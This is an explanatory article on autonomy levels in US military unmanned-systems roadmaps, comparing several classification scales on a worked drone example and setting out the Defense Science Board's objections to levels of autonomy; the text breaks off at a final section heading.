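# Autonomy levels in military unmanned-systems roadmaps and the planned reduction of human decision-making

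## What is an unmanned-systems roadmap, and what does it mean by autonomy?

An unmanned-systems roadmap is a plan that a defence ministry or an armed service publishes for its drones, ground robots and crewless boats. An unmanned system is a vehicle with no person aboard, together with its control station, data links and crew, so an unmanned aircraft can still need many people on the ground. American roadmaps mostly cover about 25 years. They describe the machines in service, set goals for later ones and list the technical problems to overcome. A recurring goal is for machines to need fewer human decisions, and several plans rank machines by level of autonomy, meaning how much they do without a person.

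The longest public series comes from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration rebranded the Department of War).

### Who writes a roadmap, and what it commits anyone to

For most of their history, the Pentagon's joint roadmaps, which cover all the armed services, came from the office that supervised weapons buying. Frank Kendall signed the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) as acting head of that office, and later approved the department's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038* (2014). ("FY" stands for fiscal year.) The charter of the office's Unmanned Aircraft Systems Task Force made it responsible for producing the roadmaps.

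The department listed the roadmap's intended readers in the FY2013-2038 edition. The list covered people in the department who write requirements, plan budgets, manage programs, run laboratories and fight. It also covered congressional staff, Congress's auditors, advocacy groups, universities, and companies deciding where to spend their own research money. In the Pentagon's news story on the release, *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap*, Garamone (2013) called the roadmap a report to Congress.

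A roadmap does not oblige anyone to buy anything. To buy a system, a service needs a requirement, which is an approved statement of a capability it lacks, and must go through a formal review that decides which requirements get money. The FY2011-2036 edition opens with fictional scenes from the 2030s, which the Department of Defense says "do not serve as requirements". In one, an underwater drone tethers itself to a nuclear submarine from the "Republic of Orangelandia". A wrecked submarine, apparently the same one, is later found off Alaska with its reactor core exposed, and nearly a hundred unmanned vehicles clean up the site.

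A roadmap may contain budget figures, but it is not a budget. The FY2013-2038 edition lists about $4.1 billion for unmanned systems in fiscal 2014, more than nine-tenths of it for aircraft. Those figures restate the president's request, and only Congress can appropriate the money.

Policy directives, by contrast, bind the department's own people. The most relevant here is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Doctrine is official guidance on how armed forces plan and conduct operations, or "how the warfighter fights", as the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* puts it. Roadmap writers hope to influence all of these by persuasion.

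### The American series

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap* (2005) covered only aircraft. In December 2007 the department combined air, land and sea systems in one volume, the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap*. *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems* (Gilmore, 2007) describes the news conference where Dyke Weatherington, a Task Force official, presented it. Weatherington was still speaking for the series six years later. The 2007 volume was something of a stopgap. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted at the time that the department was promising a properly integrated version for January 2009, and the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) appeared that April.

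The early joint editions also catalogued the vehicles. After the 2009 edition, the acquisition office surveyed its readers and moved the catalogue online, and the next edition had 108 pages, down from about 200. By then each service also had its own plan, so the new edition focused on seven problems that the services shared, including autonomy.

The newest joint edition is the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2017), which covers FY2017-2042. The Pentagon did not issue it until 28 August 2018, according to USNI News' *Pentagon Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap 2017-2042* (2018). The trade publication Inside Defense described it as the first update in four years. Its body was down to 49 pages, and autonomy was now one of four themes.

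| Plan | Issued | Issuing body |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2005-2030 | 2005 | Department of Defense |
| Unmanned Surface Vehicle Master Plan | July 2007 | Navy |
| Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032 | December 2007 | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Integrated Roadmap FY2009-2034 | April 2009 | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047 | 2009 | Air Force |
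| Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap | July 2009, again in 2011 | Robotic Systems Joint Project Office (Army and Marine Corps) |
| Concept of operations for unmanned aircraft | November 2009 | Marine Corps |
| Unmanned Aircraft Systems Roadmap 2010-2035 | 2010 | Army |
| Information Dominance Roadmap for Unmanned Systems | December 2010 | Navy |
| Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036 | October 2011 | Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics |
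| Integrated Roadmap FY2013-2038 | December 2013 | Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics |
| Integrated Roadmap FY2017-2042 | August 2018 | Assistant Secretary for Acquisition, with the acting head of research and engineering |

Nothing seems to have followed FY2017-2042. The department had described the series as biennial, so a successor was due around 2020, but by December 2026 no later joint edition was in public view. (An unpublished one is possible.)

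The Pentagon has lately issued orders rather than roadmaps. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, put a single manager in charge of smaller drones, ground robots, most crewless vessels and their software, but not the largest existing programs. The manager can set technical standards, direct changes to the services' budget submissions and halt the fielding of a system, and must submit an implementation plan within 90 days of appointment. Hegseth cited four executive orders and an earlier memo on drones as background, but no roadmap.

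Hegseth followed it in September with a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the manager's office will draft the implementation plan and recommend where the services should invest. Recommending investments is close to the roadmaps' purpose, but the timescale is now quite different. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo dated 30 November. Its deadlines begin four days later and end on 1 October 2027, when the command is to reach initial operation.

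### Automatic and autonomous systems

Military planners used the word "autonomy" for years before they tried to define it. In *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013) reviewed more than 100 official documents for MITRE, a research corporation, and found only 14 that dealt specifically with autonomy. They considered the FY2011-2036 edition the first joint roadmap to make a concerted attempt to define the term.

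The department defined autonomy by contrasting it with automatic control. An automatic system carries out preprogrammed actions. It can correct for small disturbances, but it cannot work out its own path to a goal. An autonomous system chooses its own actions to reach a goal that people have set, even in situations its designers did not foresee.

Cruise control is automatic. The driver sets a speed, and the system adjusts the throttle on hills to hold it, whether or not the car is heading the right way. An autonomous car would take a destination, such as the railway station, choose the streets, and find another way if a road was closed.

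The military counterpart of cruise control is a craft that adjusts its rudder to stay on a GPS track. As an example of autonomy, Grabowski and Rajkowski describe a November 2012 test near San Jose in which a Black Hawk helicopter flew for two hours at about 200 feet. It scanned the ground with a laser range-finder, avoided obstacles, compared possible landing areas and landed in a forest clearing, all with limited human intervention.

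The helicopter also followed a program, and people wrote all of its software, but they programmed a method for choosing an action rather than the action itself. The department later drew this distinction more clearly than it had in 2011, describing automated systems as governed by prescriptive rules that allow no deviation and autonomous systems as governed by broad rules that do allow it.

In its FY2011-2036 roadmap, the Department of Defense wrote that an automatic system can neither choose its goal nor plot a path to it. An autonomous system can plot its own path, but towards a "human-directed goal", so people set the goal in both cases. Under the roadmap's definition, an autonomous system that uses machine learning may also revise its strategies for reaching that goal.

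The Department of Defense has not always kept to its own distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. In the FY2013-2038 roadmap, it wrote that most systems with an option to operate "autonomously" at the time ran fully preprogrammed actions, which makes them automatic by its own definition. It described true autonomy as a future move from executing a mission (running the plan as written) to performing it (getting the result, even if that means departing from the plan). When one of these documents calls a machine "autonomous", it is therefore worth checking whether the machine could do anything that nobody had scripted.

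### In, on and out of the loop

Planners describe a person's control over the machine in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if the machine needs their approval for each action, on the loop if they watch the machine and can stop it, and out of the loop if they can neither approve nor stop its actions in time.

The loop is a decision cycle with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. It usually goes by its initials, OODA, and John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it from thinking about air combat. A pilot sees another aircraft, works out whose it is and where it is heading, settles on a turn, and makes the turn. That changes what there is to see, and the cycle starts again. (Engineers also speak of feedback loops with a person in them, and the military phrases probably owe something to both.)

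In the FY2013-2038 edition, the Department of Defense used the cycle as a specification for machines. It wrote that an autonomous system must run through the cycle continuously and cannot rely on a single snapshot of its surroundings. Operators would get notice of changes so that they could monitor what the system was doing with its sensors or weapons and override it if necessary.

Whether an operator is on the loop depends heavily on how much time they have to intervene. Suppose a drone's software picks out a truck as a target. If the drone waits for an operator to press a button before firing, the operator is in the loop. If it announces that it will fire in thirty seconds unless the operator cancels, the operator is on the loop. If the thirty seconds are cut to half a second, or an enemy jams the radio link, the operator is out of the loop, even though the console still has a cancel button.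 In the FY2011-2036 edition, the Department of Defense acknowledged that with the most independent machines a person "could still enter the loop in an emergency", but perhaps only after a significant delay.

### One mission, several functions

None of these terms fits a whole machine very well, because a mission consists of several jobs. An armed drone has to fly, navigate, search an area, identify what is there, choose a target and fire. The machine may do each job automatically, autonomously or not at all, and the person's role may differ from job to job. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, took roughly this view in 2012. Under its working definition, which Grabowski and Rajkowski quote, any capability that people delegate to the machine is autonomous.

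The Black Hawk flew, navigated and chose its landing place, but its task did not include selecting a target. The FY2013-2038 roadmap describes a similar scenario on the ground, which an Army research programme planned for fiscal 2014. Soldiers chasing a fugitive would tell a portable robot to cover the back door of a building. The robot would have to connect the order with the building in front of it, find a good vantage point, watch, and report anything important. It would have a lot of autonomy in moving, searching and identifying, but no part in the use of force.

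A crewed platform can also carry an autonomous weapon. The Department of Defense noted in 2011 that the United States had for decades operated defensive weapons, on crewed ships and at bases, with modes in which the weapon works autonomously under human supervision. These modes automated the engagement decision, which the department defined as both the decision to use force and the choice of the particular target. It wrote that people made that decision for the armed drones of the day.

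Small strike drones in Ukraine are a more mixed case. According to CSIS, each drone that hits a target takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the strike. Most of these drones need a constant link to an operator to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. But software that helps with navigation and recognises targets is already routine there, so the drone may do some of the steering and identifying while the commander still decides whether to attack.

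The boundaries between functions are not entirely clear. In the FY2011-2036 edition, the department proposed software that would recognise possible targets in video and draw an analyst's attention to them. Nominally, the software only identifies targets and the analyst still chooses, but if the analyst looks only at what it flags, the software has already narrowed the choice.

Some functions can also run outside the vehicle. CSIS argues that software that directs many drones at once, combining their sensor feeds and assigning targets, will soon be able to select and engage targets without a human operator in the loop. A drone with no autonomy of its own could then carry out a strike that no person had chosen, and inspecting the drone would not reveal that.

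## How do military planners sort machines into levels of autonomy?

Military planners have no single scale for autonomy. Ilachinski (2017) wrote *AI, Robots, and Swarms* for CNA, a research centre that works mainly for the US Navy, and complained in it that engineers and program managers had no shared definition of autonomy, let alone an agreed set of categories.

What they have is several scales that measure different things. Depending on the scale, a machine moves up because people decide less, because its job gets harder, because it cooperates with more vehicles, or because it learns. The same drone can sit at the bottom of one scale and halfway up another. (Ukraine has a classification of its own.)

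### The four levels in the 2011 roadmap

The simplest scale is a table in the FY2011-2036 edition. The Department of Defense called it the most commonly referenced description of levels of autonomy but did not name its author. The table below adds who starts an action at each level and who can stop it.

| Level | What the machine does | Who starts an action | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human operated | Follows commands; may report what it senses | The operator, every time | The operator |
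| 2. Human delegated | Runs functions such as engine control once someone switches them on | The operator, by switching the function on | The operator, by switching it off |
| 3. Human supervised | Performs a wide range of activities within the task it has | The operator or the machine | The operator, while supervising |
| 4. Fully autonomous | Turns goals into tasks and performs them | The machine, once it has its goals | A person in an emergency, perhaps after a significant delay |

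At level 2, the person and the machine take turns. For example, either the operator or the autopilot flies the aircraft, and the operator decides when to switch. At level 3, both the person and the machine can initiate actions. The door-watching robot from the FY2013-2038 edition would belong at this level. If a van parked in front of it, the robot could move to a better spot without approval because watching the door was its task, but it could not leave to watch a different building.

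The department's description of level 3 does not cover stopping the machine. The word "supervised" suggests a person on the loop, but the table includes no minimum response time, so a weapon that gives its supervisor half a second to intervene might still count as level 3. Level 1 matches "in the loop" fairly well. Level 2 matches none of the loop terms, since an autopilot does not need approval for each movement of the rudder, and this raises little concern.

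The department then placed existing weapons on the scale. It put armed drones at level 1, but only "for engagement decisions". A drone on autopilot flies at level 2 while its weapons stay at level 1.

It put the supervised modes of its ship and base defences at level 3. The Navy's Phalanx gun, which can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile, is one such weapon. The older weapons therefore ranked higher than the newer ones, so a high level on this scale does not indicate advanced technology. A ship's crew facing a fast missile has far less time to decide than a crew whose drone is circling a house.

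The department also used the levels to state a policy that, for the foreseeable future, people would keep deciding on the use of force and on individual targets in unmanned systems. The policy did not cover the ship and base defences, because they protect crewed ships and installations.

The department wanted a machine's level of autonomy to adjust during a mission, according to the operator's workload and the machine's estimate of the operator's intent. Engineers call this sliding autonomy. The term "level 3 vehicle" then describes only the vehicle's current level, which the vehicle may have set itself.

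### Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The scale describes ten ways a person and a computer can share a single decision, rather than ranking the vehicles themselves.

| Step | How the person and the computer share the decision |
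|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides, then hands the job to the computer to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not take |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it |
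| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell anyone |

Control passes from the operator to the machine between steps 5 and 6. If the operator is asleep, the machine takes no action at step 5 but goes ahead at step 6.

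In the original wording of step 6, the computer informs the person in "plenty of time" to stop it, but in the later wording, which *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) follows, the operator has only a limited time to veto. Both versions are called step 6, although the difference matters a lot for a weapon. Step 10 is also worded more bluntly in the later version, in which the computer ignores the operator.

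Steps 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns, mostly after the machine has acted. If the machine can undo its mistakes, a report afterwards is a real check, because the person can order it to do so. A missile strike can't be undone, so the report is more useful to an investigator than to the operator.

The scale is most useful at its lower end. In steps 2 to 5, a person still makes the final decision, but the computer increasingly shapes the choice, from laying out every option to presenting one and waiting for approval. The roadmap's four levels barely reflect this difference. Sheridan and Verplank's steps are also incomplete, because they begin with options and barely cover how the machine gathers its information. Ilachinski noted that some later schemes make fine distinctions about what a system decides, while others do so about how it acquires information and forms options.

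Researchers who study how people work with machines widely adopted the ten steps, and designers applied similar ideas to drones. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes a test system built with separate levels for each of four operator tasks: allocation, route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. An experimenter can assign route planning to the computer and weapon control to the operator, then change that division and see how people cope.

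### The Air Force's levels, from one aircraft to a swarm

The Air Force Research Laboratory instead asked how much of a pilot's thinking the software could do. In 2002, a team from the laboratory described its work as designing algorithms "to replace pilot decision functions", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*. Bruce Clough of the laboratory published the resulting scale, the Autonomous Control Levels.

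The heads of the services' research laboratories adopted a ten-level version, which the Pentagon printed in its aircraft-only plan, *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005). The first four levels concern a single aircraft:

1. A person guides the aircraft remotely.
2. The aircraft diagnoses its own condition in real time.
3. It adapts to failures and to changing flight conditions.
4. It replans its route on board.

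Levels 5 to 10 apply to groups of aircraft. At level 5 the aircraft coordinate, and at level 6 they revise their tactical plan together. Level 7 is for groups with tactical goals, level 8 for distributed control, and level 9 for groups with strategic goals. Level 10 is for fully autonomous swarms.

Planners used this scale to track progress and set targets. In the 2005 roadmap, they plotted aircraft against the levels on a chart running from 1955 to 2025, together with the goals of two development programmes, one for a combat jet and one for an armed helicopter. The services meant to reach higher levels, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's steps do not imply that higher is better.

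The surrounding chapter predicted that microprocessors would match the speed of the human brain around 2015, and said a combat drone might download its equivalent of fighter-pilot school in seconds. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how many lines of code amount to "thinking", and that software was generally worse than people at recognising patterns.

Clough's own version starts at level 0 with radio-controlled drones. As *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) summarises it, a drone at level 1 executes a preplanned mission, one at level 2 can switch between several stored plans, and levels 3 to 5 add ways of handling faults and contingencies. Higher levels add cooperation between aircraft. The numbering is unreliable, since the summary gives the total as nine levels but numbers them from 0 to 9, which makes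 ten.

In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) count eleven levels. They also point out that Clough initially put the boundary between single aircraft and groups between levels 4 and 5, then moved it to between levels 5 and 6 in the final set. A "level 5" drone could therefore be one that operates alone or as part of a group, depending on the version.

Baker and Phillips's more serious objection is to putting autonomy and cooperation on one ladder. If cooperation starts at level 5 or 6, every aircraft must apparently master the lower levels before it can join a group. They think this is too restrictive for mixed groups, where some members may do an important job without much autonomy. A plausible example is a drone that circles overhead and relays radio signals for the others. The Air Force Research Laboratory, where the ladder came from, sponsored their paper.

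They propose six levels for spacecraft instead, numbered 0 to 5 to match the levels for self-driving cars. They apply the same levels to a single satellite or a whole swarm. They say the levels are meant to help explain to lawmakers, officials and the public what a spacecraft can do.

### Three scores instead of one

By 2003 there were enough competing terms that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called practitioners together to sort them out. People from more than 20 civilian and military government organisations attended the first workshop that July. Another sixteen had taken place by the end of 2007, and Clough was among the contributors. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the result.

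The group scored a machine on three axes: human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity. Strictly, only human independence is the "level of autonomy" in this framework, and the other two scores provide context for it. The group used a washing machine to show why that context is needed. A washing machine runs a whole cycle without human help, so it would rank near the top of a scale that counts only human involvement. People don't usually think of it as highly autonomous, because its job is simple and little happens inside the drum that its designers did not expect.

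Each axis runs from 0 to 10. Huang and colleagues described the scores in bands:

| Score | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remote control | The simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple |
| 1-3 | A person decides and sets waypoints, interacting 66% to 95% of the time | Tasks for a part of the vehicle | Static and simple, with low risk |
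| 4-6 | A person approves decisions and sets tactical goals, 36% to 65% of the time | Tasks for a vehicle, with limited real-time planning | Changing but simple |
| 7-9 | The machine informs people, who set strategic goals, 6% to 35% of the time | Team missions, with much real-time planning | Fast-changing and hostile |
| 10 | Almost no human interaction | Missions for teams of teams, at human-level performance | The most uncertainty and the least margin for error |

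An evaluator calculates these scores by breaking a mission into tasks, rating the tasks on detailed measures (such as the share of the plan that the machine produced itself), and taking a weighted average for each axis.

The three axes could also be averaged, but Huang and colleagues warned that a single number would probably be too simple. They gave an example with three sets of scores for mission, environment and independence, in that order: 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6. Each set averages 5, but the second describes an easy job that the machine does nearly unaided, and the third describes a hard job in an easy place. A buyer who wanted one of these two machines would not be satisfied with the other.

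To score a machine in general under the framework, rather than on one mission, an evaluator might have to break down every mission it could perform in every environment it might meet. Huang and colleagues admitted that this would take an enormous effort. Their definition of an unmanned system also excluded missiles, rockets and artillery but included "unattended munitions", so it is unclear whether it covers a drone that destroys itself by hitting its target.

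The main military user was the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which at the time had the Pentagon's largest planned family of robots. The Army needed a way to specify in its requirements how much autonomy it expected, and to test whether the robots had it. Huang and colleagues recognised that it needed both a detailed tool for engineers and testers and a quick one for decision-makers.

For the short version, the programme's lead contractors listed five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. This was again a single scale of human involvement, roughly what the three axes were meant to replace. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. Some of NIST's terms survived, and three of the names in the 2011 roadmap's table (human operated, human delegated and human supervised) also appear in the ALFUS framework as types of interaction between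 people and robots.

NIST's group separately named four operating modes, which people often mistake for autonomy levels. *Advanced Algorithms of Collision Free Navigation and Flocking for Autonomous UAVs* (2021) explains them for drones. Under remote control, a pilot steers without any feedback from the drone's sensors, so the drone has to stay in sight. In teleoperation, the pilot steers using sensor feedback and can be much further away. A semi-autonomous drone flies itself between the points where it needs a human decision, and a fully autonomous drone makes all its decisions on board.

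### NATO's scale

In the 2011 roadmap's account of autonomy, the department also cited a 2004 study by the NATO Industrial Advisory Group, through which defence companies advise the alliance. As later papers summarise it, the study had four levels. At level 1, an operator controls the system remotely. At level 2, the system is automated and reacts in ways its designers built in. At level 3, it is autonomous but does not learn, so it pursues goals under a fixed set of rules. At level 4, it can change its own rules as it learns, within limits it cannot change.

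This scale sorts machines by what determines their behaviour: an operator, a script, a set of rules, or rules that the machine has revised. The step from level 2 to level 3 is essentially the department's distinction between automatic and autonomous systems. The levels do not directly depend on how much time a person has to intervene.

Some writers have since made learning more central to autonomy. *Beyond Pixie Dust* (2022), a briefing from the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower think tank, defines an autonomous system as one that directs itself "in an adaptive manner", and takes this to imply some machine learning. Under that definition, a machine at NATO's level 3 might not be autonomous.

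A NATO standard for drone control stations has five levels of interoperability, which are easy to confuse with levels of autonomy. They describe what one country's control station can do with another country's drone, from receiving its pictures second-hand to launching and landing it, so a drone with no autonomy can reach the highest level.

### One drone on every scale

Suppose an operator loads a route into an armed drone, along with a rule for what to do if the radio link fails, and orders it to take off. The drone takes off by itself and flies the route. Software scanning its video flags a truck. The operator looks at the truck and approves a strike, and the drone fires. Later the link fails, and after two minutes the drone flies home along a stored path and lands.

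None of the people who devised the scales scored this drone. The placements below are readings of their wording, and some are debatable.

| Step | 2011 roadmap | Sheridan and Verplank | Autonomous Control Levels (2005) | NATO study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes off on command | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flies the planned route | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flags a truck | 1 | 3 or 4 | No matching level | 2, or 4 if it keeps learning |
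| Fires after approval | 1 | 5 | No matching level | 1 |
| Returns when the link fails | 3 or 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The drone's take-off and planned route are the easiest parts to classify. The drone is carrying out a plan that a person wrote, so every scale gives it a low level of autonomy. In its 2005 roadmap, however, the Pentagon credited an experimental drone called Condor with "fully autonomous flight" by 1989, because it could go from take-off to landing without human intervention. Under the department's later distinction between automatic and autonomous systems, Condor would count as automatic if it was following a script.

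The two scales differ most clearly on firing, which is at level 1, the bottom of the roadmap's scale, but at step 5, the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's. If a second drone lacked the recognition software, its operator would have to search the video and find the truck unaided. The roadmap would still put that drone's shot at level 1, because a person makes the decision in both cases and level 1 allows the machine to pass on information. Sheridan and Verplank's scale would put it at step 1. The ratings differ because the roadmap's scale records who makes the final decision, while Sheridan and Verplank's also records how far the machine has narrowed the choice by then.

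The Air Force's Autonomous Control Levels do not account for whether a person approves each shot. If the drone no longer needed approval, and instead attacked whatever its software flagged and reported afterwards, the shot would rise from step 5 to step 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale and from level 1 to level 3 or 4 on the roadmap's. The drone's Air Force level would stay the same, because it would be no better at handling faults or planning routes. If the drone still needed approval but two more drones joined it and the three divided the search area among themselves, the Air Force level would rise to at least 5, although a person would still approve every shot. Someone using this scale to judge human control over force would learn almost nothing, and could easily be more alarmed by the three drones that need approval than by the single drone that doesn't.

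Nobody can stop the drone as it flies home with the link down, so in terms of human control this is the most independent part of the sortie. It is also among the least intelligent parts, because the drone is only following a rule that the operator loaded before take-off. The flight home fits the roadmap's level 3 because the drone starts the action itself within its assigned task, and level 4 because any human intervention would have to wait. It is level 2 in the NATO study, where the levels depend on the origin of the behaviour, in this case a script. On the Air Force's scale, a lost link counts as another failure to adapt to, and the drone would reach level 4 if it worked out a new way home around a storm.

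ALFUS does not fit in the table because it scores whole missions. Its descriptions of human independence suggest two different bands for this drone: 1 to 3 because the operator sets waypoints, and 4 to 6 because the operator approves decisions. The share of time the operator spends on the drone could decide between them. If the operator is busy with it for five hours of a ten-hour sortie, the share is 50%, which falls in the 4 to 6 band. On a day with more trucks, the operator might be busy for seven and a half hours, or 75%, and the same drone would drop to the 1 to 3 band.

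The time measure has another awkward consequence. If the operator has to look after three more drones and gives each one less attention, the first drone's independence score goes up. Nothing about the drone has improved. (Huang and colleagues had other measures on this axis, including workload and how often the robot takes the initiative, which would dilute the effect.)

The truck-hunting mission would probably score in the lower half for complexity. Its environment score would depend on whether the drone flew over an empty test range or a battlefield with jamming. In an early briefing on the framework, NIST listed independence from the operator's radio link as one measure of environmental difficulty. Under that version, the flight home would count toward the environment score rather than toward independence from people, which is nearly the opposite of how the roadmap treats it.

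Baker and Phillips's spacecraft levels suit this drone rather well because they separate looking after the machine from doing the job. At level 3, a spacecraft may act on its own plans for dealing with faults without approval from the ground, but it must submit its mission plans to people and wait. If flying home is a response to a fault and firing is a mission decision, the whole sortie fits at level 3. Even at level 0, a spacecraft can put itself into a safe mode when something goes wrong, which Baker and Phillips do not treat as much of a step towards autonomy.

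No single number describes the drone's autonomy well. Using its highest-scoring step would make it sound like a weapon out of human control just because of a homing rule. Using its lowest would hide the software that chose the truck, and an average would not describe any part of the flight. By 2012 the Defense Science Board had decided that the effort to define autonomy was a waste of time and money, but scoring each function separately avoids at least this problem. The 2005 test system did that with its four operator tasks, and the department did something similar in 2011 when it limited its level 1 label to engagement decisions. The Mitchell Institute briefers also separated the functions that fly and navigate an aircraft from those that perform its mission. They complained that the Pentagon's official drone categories left out autonomy altogether and that NIST's framework did not specifically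 address aircraft.

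## Why did the Pentagon's own advisers reject levels of autonomy?

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, rejected levels of autonomy even though it wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomy. The Pentagon had asked the Board how it could use autonomy "more aggressively". In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Board said the services were neglecting software that already worked, such as programs that land a drone or bring it home when its radio link fails. The Board thought levels made this problem worse because they led engineers to build the wrong things and probably made commanders more nervous about autonomy.

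### How the task force reached its verdict

A task force of the Board studied the technology, current research and the services' plans for autonomy. It finished gathering information in October 2011, the month the department issued its roadmap with the four-level table, and the Board delivered the report the following July. The task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and judged them "not particularly helpful" to designers, and even counter-productive. This was expert judgement, not based on an experiment comparing systems designed with and without levels.

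The Defense Science Board objected that levels draw attention to the computer, even though a mission depends on what the computer and its operator can do together. Levels also suggest that machine intelligence comes in separate steps, and that a vehicle can stay on one step for a whole mission.

The Board attributed the problem to a misreading of Sheridan's levels, which were only a vocabulary for describing a given moment in a mission. Planners assumed that each level was harder to build than the one below it and turned the levels into milestones. The Board also considered the resulting autonomy roadmaps counter-productive.

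Suppose an Air Force program has to reach level 4 on the Autonomous Control Levels, where the aircraft replans its own route. The contractor writes the replanning software, and the program passes its milestone. But level 4 doesn't require a display that shows the operator where the aircraft is now going and why, so the unit assigns an extra person to work that out.

That example is invented, but the Defense Science Board described the same pattern of designs that cope badly with the unexpected, extra staff to fill the gaps, and operators who do not trust the system. But when it argued against levels, it did not name a program that had gone wrong this way. It also blamed staffing problems on the rush to get drones into combat, so it is hard to tell how much harm the levels did.

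The Board's point about fear is easier to follow, because planners usually label the highest level "fully autonomous", which sounds like a machine that nobody controls. The Board replied that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, and that there are "no fully autonomous soldiers, sailors, airmen or Marines" either. This is a bit glib, because a court martial can try a soldier but not a machine, and "to some degree" would include a supervisor with half a second to intervene.

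The Board recommended that the department abandon the debate over levels and adopt a framework of three "views". Officials would apply all three when they set requirements, approved designs and reviewed programs. The Board offered the framework as a starting point for the department to refine.

The Board still had to define autonomy, and called it a capability that lets an action be automatic or, within programmed limits, "self-governing". This definition includes automatic systems, which the department had just excluded from autonomy.

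### One drone mission in the Board's framework

The Board's framework is used to work out who does each mental task, when they do it, and what might get worse if software takes it over. It assigns no number to the truck-hunting drone, which got a different number on every scale.

The first view, the "cognitive echelon", covers the three roles the Defense Science Board distinguished: the operator of the vehicle and its sensors, the section leader who plans missions and coordinates vehicles, and the mission commander who follows the wider situation. The second view, the mission timeline, divides the flight into a beginning, a middle and an end. The table below combines the two views for the truck hunt. Its division of work is only an illustration.

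| Person | Before take-off | Search and strike | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Software handles the take-off | Software flies the route and flags a truck; the operator examines it and approves the strike | Software flies the drone home and lands it |
| Section leader | Software proposes routes and a plan for a lost link; the leader chooses | The leader replans when the trucks change roads | The leader sends another drone to cover the gap |
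| Mission commander | The commander assigns drones and weapons to areas, and limits what each drone may do alone | The commander decides which kinds of truck are worth attacking | Software sorts the video; the commander decides where to search next |

Most scales of autonomy would describe little beyond the operator's job. The Board found that the services had also focused too narrowly, putting most of their autonomy into vehicles while commanders who had to match dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets still did much of that work by hand. The Board thought planning software could help these commanders a lot. Such software would not change a drone's level of autonomy, although the whole operation might need fewer people.

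The third view is a list of five trade-offs between people and machines. The Board thought that autonomy expands what a system can do, but that neglecting any one of these trade-offs can undo the gain.

- **Fitness** is the balance between performing best in expected conditions and coping with surprises. Software that recognises trucks very well may be useless once the enemy switches to motorbikes.
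- **Plans** sets efficiency against thoroughness. A drone can follow its stored route cheaply, but it may keep searching a road after the bridge on it has collapsed.
- **Impact** concerns whether to concentrate decisions in one place or distribute them. A drone that decides more on board can operate in radio silence, but the team may then struggle to keep track of it.
- **Perspectives** sets the close view against the wide one. The camera may show one truck in great detail while the rest of the convoy turns off behind it.
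- **Responsibility** is the balance between short-term and long-term goals. If the machine handles the landing, the crew can think about the mission instead.

(The Board's own summary list seems to have swapped the descriptions of impact and perspectives. The version here follows its table and its longer discussion.)

The Defense Science Board gave figures for these. Under fitness, it said planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols going and then faced demand for 85 around the clock. It was "not uncommon" for one patrol to need 170 people. Under perspectives, it reported that the extra data from Predator drones had required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of what the Predator collected reached soldiers on foot. Under responsibility, it suggested that automatic take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30%.

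These figures are useful to a buyer, because knowing only that the Predator's engagement decisions were at level 1 would give no reason to expect a shortage of analysts.

### What a single scale leaves out

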